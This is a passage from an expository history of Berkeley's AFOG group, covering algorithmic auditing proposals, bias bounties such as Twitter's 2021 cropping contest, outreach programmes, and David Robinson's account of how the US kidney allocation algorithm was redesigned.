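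Raji and colleagues left out some of the earlier doubts about auditing, including Power's work and the firms that passed their audits before failing in 2008. They did warn that audits could become "acts of reputation management", and conceded that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. A more basic difficulty is that the company is audited against its own principles, so it could pass by promising little. Raji and colleagues noted that critics find such principles vague, and they did not specify how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be. The procedure seems most useful to a firm that already wants to find its mistakes, though the records it produces could later help an outside inspector.

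### Two papers that thank AFOG's members

Mulligan and colleagues designed the "Fairness Analytic" in their 2019 paper on fairness to help people identify what they disagree about, which they need to do before they can write a better standard. It is a set of discussion questions under six headings: what fairness is for (theory), whose viewpoint counts and where the system ends (relationship to society), what would violate fairness (unfairness), who should receive it and in what form (protection), who must deliver it and how (provision), and where and when it applies (context).

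Applying the questions to the COMPAS dispute shows that the vendor and ProPublica could have agreed on the purpose of treating each defendant with respect but differed over what that required. Both examined the scores but paid little attention to the hearings where judges use them.

Mulligan and colleagues also gave an example of why an auditor shouldn't rely on outcomes alone. In it, a model accepts 80% of men based on their characteristics, and someone then accepts 80% of women by lottery. The acceptance rates are equal, but the women's qualifications have no effect on which of them are accepted.

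The analytic can't settle a dispute, and its developers did not intend it to. They tested it on a controversy that other researchers had already analyzed in detail, which made the test easy. One of the developers hoped to use it in pilot projects on risk assessment in 16 California counties, where participants would have had to choose a meaning of fairness before the argument began.

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* proposes letting defendants choose the standard for judging software that prosecutors use as evidence, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant's DNA is present in a mixture from several people. One of these programs, STRmix, has been used in more than 220,000 cases, according to its creator. The paper's six authors include Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt, who had spoken on the workshop's first panel.

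They worry that a good average can hide failures in the cases that matter. For example, a program that got 99% of 900 two-person mixtures right and 70% of 100 four-person mixtures right would have an overall accuracy of 96.1%, but the relevant figure for a defendant whose case depends on a four-person mixture would be 70%.

Abebe and colleagues therefore proposed "robust adversarial testing". The defence chooses a family F of test distributions, each of which resembles the defendant's case in some way, such as the number of contributors or the amount of DNA. It also chooses a check, for example that the error rate must stay below 5%. The tool A passes only if

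check(A, Q) = Pass for every distribution Q in F.

The tool fails if it fails any one test. In the invented example, the program's error rate would be within the 5% limit on the full set of mixtures but exceed it on the four-person ones. The tool also fails if there are too few relevant samples to measure the error rate with confidence, so the prosecution cannot benefit from a lack of testing.

The danger is that a defence lawyer will pick only cases in which the tool is known to fail. A judge can exclude irrelevant tests under the rules of evidence, but Abebe and colleagues did not say how to resolve a dispute over relevance. Defence lawyers also need access to the software. The vendor of TrueAllele at first offered to let one defence team view its code on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. The vendor's chief executive co-authored seven of eight validation studies of the program.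 Abebe and colleagues wanted judges to stop accepting trade secrecy as a reason to withhold such software, and governments to pay for technical staff in public defenders' offices.

Mulligan and colleagues thanked AFOG's members for "insightful discussions of fairness", and Abebe and colleagues thanked them for discussions and comments on drafts. The acknowledgments show that members discussed the work with both groups, but not which ideas came from AFOG or whether the conversations took place at a public event or an ordinary meeting. Both papers thank many other people as well. Abebe and colleagues gave their strongest thanks to two lawyers from public defenders' offices and several other practitioners, without whom they said the work "would not have been possible". The 2019 paper is more closely connected to AFOG, since Mulligan directed the group and she and Kroll had both taken part in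 the workshop. It also thanks Jen Gennai of Google.

### Paying outsiders to find bias

Smart's write-up also took up an idea from computer security, where companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws in their software. *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, by Amit Elazari Bar On, a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley and a member of AFOG, proposed similar payments for reports of bias in algorithms. The proposal predated the workshop by at least a month, since Today's General Counsel summarised the article in *A Call For Algorithm Bounty Hunters* on 15 May 2018.

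The argument was partly legal, because researchers who scrape a website or create sock puppets may break its terms of use and risk liability under American anti-hacking law. In a talk that August, *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty*, Elazari (2018) showed Facebook's terms, which forbade false personal information and automated data collection without permission. A bounty programme avoids the problem by contract, because the company invites and pays for the research. Elazari wanted a market "free from capture and corporate corruption", but the legal protection depends on the company's invitation, so the company still decides what outsiders may examine.

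Twitter held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty competition in 2021. Users had complained the year before that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces over black ones. Twitter confirmed that the software did not treat everyone equally and published the code. From 30 July to 6 August, anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, could submit evidence of further harms, according to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). Tech Brew reported in *Twitter just led first-ever bug bounty AI bias* (2021) that the company gave out $7,000 in prizes.

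The entrants found problems beyond those in the company's own study. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the software favoured slimmer people and lighter skin, according to DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People*. The second-placed team found that it cropped elderly and disabled people out of pictures, and the third-placed entrant found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. Twitter's researchers had acknowledged that their study reduced race to black and white.

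The contest is good evidence that outsiders notice things that a company's staff miss. It is weaker evidence that companies will welcome outsiders, because Twitter had already begun to reduce its use of automatic cropping, had little to lose, and described the contest as a one-off. The idea doesn't seem to have come from AFOG. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team, got it at the hacking conference DEF CON, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021).

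*The new weapon in the fight against biased algorithms* reported that Raji next studied bounties with the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. The group found that a few companies had extended their programmes beyond security. Rockstar Games, for example, covered errors in cheat-detection software. No clear best practices had emerged. The group also concluded that bounties need other mechanisms to assess and act on the reports, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022).

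### Required audits and FAccT's outreach

Smart's recommendations were voluntary, but governments have since begun to require some oversight. By early 2024 New York City required bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions, and the European Union's draft AI Act provided for outside oversight of some high-risk systems. However, a law can require an audit without ensuring that it is thorough. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for conducting audits, and noted that calls for audits often did not specify what access auditors should have.

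Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessments show a related problem. Federal agencies must complete one before they deploy an automated decision system. Ramaravind Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues, who organised a session on the assessments for the 2026 FAccT conference, credit the published ones with improving public accountability. But they argue that the forms record an agency's answers without its reasoning, which hides basic assumptions, such as what counts as harm. Although they criticise the forms rather than measure how the systems treat people, their argument suggests that Smart was right to worry about audits that outsiders cannot interpret. They planned to publish extra questions that advocates, lawyers and affected communities could put to an agency.

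Their session was part of CRAFT, a FAccT track meant to reach people outside research, including journalists, community organisers, artists and people who work in governance. Another 2026 session brought together campaigners against harmful welfare software in Colombia, France, India and Poland. In a third, 30 researchers, practitioners, policy experts and organisers were to draft recommendations on AI policy for transgender people. Smart and Kroll were listed for a session on what research and policy might aim for instead of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks.

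CRAFT partly provides the wider discussion that Smart asked for in 2018, though more of its sessions are designed for activists and affected communities than for the legislators and regulators on Smart's list. The welfare session, for instance, was to produce a guide to tactics of resistance and how researchers can support them. The guide was not intended for officials who run welfare systems, though they might learn a good deal from it.

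## Public lectures and a book panel, 2021–2022

AFOG also began trying to reach non-specialists, starting with students on its own campus. In November 2020 it won a grant from the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN), a group of 36 colleges and universities that train people to use technical skills in the public interest. The network made 25 grants that year, worth nearly $4 million in total, according to New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost* (2020).

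The grant made AFOG less dependent on Google, but some of the money still originated in the technology industry. The network's funders included the Hewlett Foundation and Schmidt Futures, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded. The connection was looser than in 2018, when Google employees helped plan the workshop.

### Students as the new audience

AFOG worked with two Berkeley partners, Cal NERDS, a diversity programme in the sciences, and the D-Lab, which teaches data science. Their joint project, FIAT Justice Scholars, aimed to prepare students for careers in public interest technology. Mulligan and Burrell (2020), in *UCB Algorithmic Justice at UC-Berkeley*, wrote that students struggled to find intellectual communities, and that technology fields lacked diversity, partly because of gatekeeping and too much emphasis on technical ability. The project offered workshops,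 lectures and practical help such as money for internships.

The partners told New America that women and students from marginalised groups often cared a great deal about the social effects of technology, but that undergraduate science courses left little room for the subject. Graduate students in law, public health or social work might want to study technology, but their departments encouraged them to stay within their disciplines.

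In January 2021 the partners ran a "STEMinist" bootcamp, for which 120 students registered. It included an overview of the sciences, an introduction to coding and conversations with role models. The bootcamp was very different from the discussions with Google engineers about definitions of fairness, but it addressed technical illiteracy, one of the kinds of opacity Burrell described in her 2016 paper. A short introduction to coding would not equip anyone to audit a risk score, though it might persuade some students to keep learning.

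In May 2021 AFOG was looking for a postdoctoral researcher to spend half of a year-long post on this work. The duties included organising four workshops and measuring whether the project was producing a group of public interest technologists, according to UC Berkeley's *PIT-UN Postdoc Researcher School of Information University of California, Berkeley* (2021). The notice described AFOG's speaker series as "ongoing", so the lectures and panels mentioned on other organisations' websites are probably only some of those it held. In August 2021 Burrell became director of research at Data & Society, a research institute, according to a Platform Economies biography that still listed her as AFOG's co-director.

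### Zuckerman on small networks, Petty on consent

Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of digital media, gave the first lecture under the grant. The only published account of it appears to be a doctoral student's remark that New America quoted. The student said Zuckerman challenged the assumption that bigger is better in social media, and in technology generally, and asked what small networks might do for communities.

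That idea is relevant to Burrell and colleagues' complaint that users cannot dispute a large platform's rules. Members of a small network could more easily write the rules themselves. But a small network may have nobody to deal with serious abuse, and its members may agree on rules that shut other people out. Small networks also do not help a defendant or a benefits applicant, who cannot choose which system to be judged by. It is unclear from one listener's remark how Zuckerman dealt with such objections.

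Tawana Petty, an organiser from Detroit, was due to speak next, on 14 April 2021. New America announced the lecture the day before, but no account of the talk seems to be public. Bussey's undated interview with Petty, in *Creating a Culture of Consent for Our Digital Future*, covers her concerns about the effects of surveillance and data extraction on marginalised communities. Consent is a different test from the ones that dominated the first panel in 2018, because a system that is equally accurate for every group may still track people who never agreed to it.

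Petty also described "DiscoTech", short for "Discovering Technology", a series of events that the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition organizes. Petty does not claim to be an online security trainer, and the coalition brings in specialists when it needs them. By contrast, specialists had hosted AFOG's workshop and discussed how other people might get a say.

### A panel on the kidney algorithm

On 10 October 2022 AFOG co-sponsored a panel on *Voices in the Code*, David Robinson's book about how the United States rewrote the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. The panel was part of the "Authors Meet Critics" series at Social Science Matrix, a Berkeley research centre. It was free and open to the public, in person or online, according to Bay Area Science. Robinson, who taught at Apple University, Apple's in-house school, was joined by two critics, Mulligan and Iason Gabriel, a research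 scientist at DeepMind.

Matrix released a recording as a podcast. The published description, *Voices in the Code*, summarises the book and lists the speakers but does not cover Gabriel's or Mulligan's criticisms. Robinson's side of the discussion is easier to reconstruct because he presented the book on another panel later that year at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. Hendrix (2023) published the transcript in *Voices in the Code*.

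The shortage of treatment for kidney failure raised moral questions long before software was involved. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a Seattle doctor, made a Teflon tube that let patients have dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, for years rather than about a month. Scribner had four machines, far too few for his patients, so a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, decided who would live. The committee had no clear rules, reportedly favoured men with families to support, and closed after a public backlash. Robinson told this story in an interview with the book's publisher, Russell Sage Foundation, titled *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*. In the early 1970s Congress avoided the choice by paying for dialysis for everyone who needed it.

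Congress could not solve the shortage of kidneys with money. In the early 1980s a new drug made transplants between strangers possible, and about 100,000 Americans are now waiting for an organ. A non-profit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), runs the software that ranks them. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an account of an earlier talk by Robinson, the ranking rules were wasting kidneys by 2003. A young donor's kidney might go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient received an old donor's kidney and later needed another transplant.

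### Three attempts at a fair rule

The first plan was to give each kidney to the person who would gain the most from it, measured in "life years from transplant", or LYFT:

LYFT = expected years of life with the transplant − expected years of life on dialysis

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 35 more years with a transplant and 15 without, and a 60-year-old would live 14 more years with one and 6 without. These numbers are invented to show the pattern. The younger patient gains 20 years and the older one 8, so the younger patient gets the kidney.

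Hundreds of people discussed the plan at an airport hotel in Dallas in February 2007. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the system but does not run it, had forecast that the share of kidneys going to people in their 20s would rise from 7% to 23%, and that the share going to people in their 50s would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told the meeting that this was unfair because the plan would punish him for having looked after himself for decades and so not needing a kidney when he was younger.

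Robinson also objected that otherwise healthy patients would gain the most years of life, and that they tended to be richer and whiter. Kidney failure is three to four times as common among black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of worse access to medical care. The formula would have counted the effects of that worse access against black patients.

The planners dropped LYFT and proposed to give the youngest fifth of kidneys to the youngest fifth of patients. For the other kidneys, donor and recipient could be no more than 15 years apart. This would have kept each age group's chances roughly as they were, but the government argued that using age so explicitly broke the Age Discrimination Act.

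The final version, introduced in late 2014, was a compromise. Robinson told the Russell Sage Foundation that the youngest and healthiest organs would go to the youngest and healthiest recipients, while everyone on the list would still have some chance of a transplant. Stanford HAI describes this version in almost the opposite way, with waiting time deciding who gets the youngest fifth of kidneys, but Robinson's own account is probably more reliable.

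A less noticeable change was in how waiting time was counted. Under the old rules, it began when a doctor put a patient on the list. If two people started dialysis on the same day but one doctor took two years longer to list a patient, that patient stayed two years behind. The new rules counted from the start of dialysis. After 2014, black and white patients on the list received transplants at more similar rates. Other rules changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much this one contributed, but it removed an obvious advantage for people with better doctors.

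### What participation could and could not change

The kidney case is a practical test of some of the workshop's advice on audits and public involvement. The forecasts let Grawe see how a formula would affect people his age before it took effect. The registry, which was independent of UNOS, also published annual reports in plain language. Robinson had once argued that publishing more data would be enough to bring the public in. He changed his mind because the kidney debate depended on people with the time and money to turn the data into graphs and summaries.

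It also changed his view of public participation. He had thought of opinions as raw material for officials to collect, but the participants gradually changed one another's ideas of what was fair. Taking part was expensive, especially for people who were ill or poor. Robinson thought the transplant community had handled this badly, and pointed to public budget meetings in Brazil that had provided childcare and food.

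The algorithm also narrowed the debate. For ten years people argued about age and benefit but hardly mentioned geography, although waiting times could be up to 20 times longer in some areas than in others, and wealthy patients could join several lists. The new formula also didn't help people who never got onto a list. Transplant centres may be reluctant to accept patients who seem likely to struggle with care after surgery, because bad outcomes count against the centre.

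In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the boundaries that kept her from receiving organs from New Jersey. UNOS later replaced fixed zones with a radius around each donor's hospital. Robinson told the Knight panel that a court had settled important questions within days, after a participatory process that took a decade. A lawsuit can force an issue onto the agenda, but a judge working that quickly has little time to hear from everyone whom a new boundary would harm.

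Robinson called numbers a "moral anesthetic". When officials say that one patient had more allocation points than another, a cruel choice sounds like arithmetic. But he thought this could be useful, since somebody has to choose and no choice will save everyone. His argument is fair for a score whose purpose the public has already debated, but much weaker for one that a vendor designed in private.

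It is unclear how widely the lessons of the kidney case apply. Robinson came to it because his law students at Georgetown were tired of reading about badly governed software and looked for an example that had gone relatively well. A case chosen for its success can show that public deliberation is possible, but not how often it works. At the Knight panel, Deborah Raji, who had led the 2020 paper on internal auditing and was now a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, said that people turned down for a job or a flat may not know that an employer or landlord used an algorithm. Kidney patients know that they are waiting, and they have doctors and patient groups to speak for them. They also agree with the surgeons that kidneys should go to patients, whereas the parties to a dispute over bail may disagree about whether the court should jail anyone before trial.

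### Government service and AFOG's later activity

Mulligan is the clearest link between AFOG and government. In 2023, within months of the book panel, she joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where she was Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer until 2024. There is no evidence that AFOG's events led to the appointment, and her earlier work explains it at least as well. In 1994 she was among the first staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and in 1998 she testified to a Senate subcommittee.

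AFOG's other members seem to have gone more often to companies and research organisations. In its 2021 job notice, UC Berkeley named four destinations for former AFOG scholars: the AI Now Institute, the Partnership on AI, and teams at Google and Microsoft. None is a government body, though AI Now and the Partnership on AI both try to influence policy.

AFOG co-sponsored a talk at Matrix by Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist, on 5 May 2026, according to Matrix Podcast's *The Irrational Decision* (2026), though this does not show whether AFOG still held its own meetings. Recht spoke with Marion Fourcade, who had been on AFOG's second panel in 2018 and now directed Matrix. In his book, Recht traces how mathematical methods from the 1940s came to define what counts as a rational decision. He argues that automated decisions work well where the rules are clear, the goal is well defined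 and the setting is tightly limited, but tend towards absurdity elsewhere, according to the description in Social Science Matrix's *Matrix Podcast*. The kidney case fits this argument, since most of the ten years went on deciding what the goal should be.

Other Berkeley groups also held similar events. The UC Berkeley AI & Society Community drew more than 100 people to its first gathering in February 2025 and planned to meet every other week that autumn. A doctoral training programme, Computational Research for Equity in the Legal System, ran public talks on subjects close to AFOG's. In one, a sociologist presented an analysis of every California parole hearing transcript from November 2007 to November 2019. In another, recorded in Matrix Podcast's *Algorithms of Distinction* (2026), Julien Migozzi argued that credit scores had carried racial inequality into South Africa's housing market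 after apartheid, even though they appear race-neutral.
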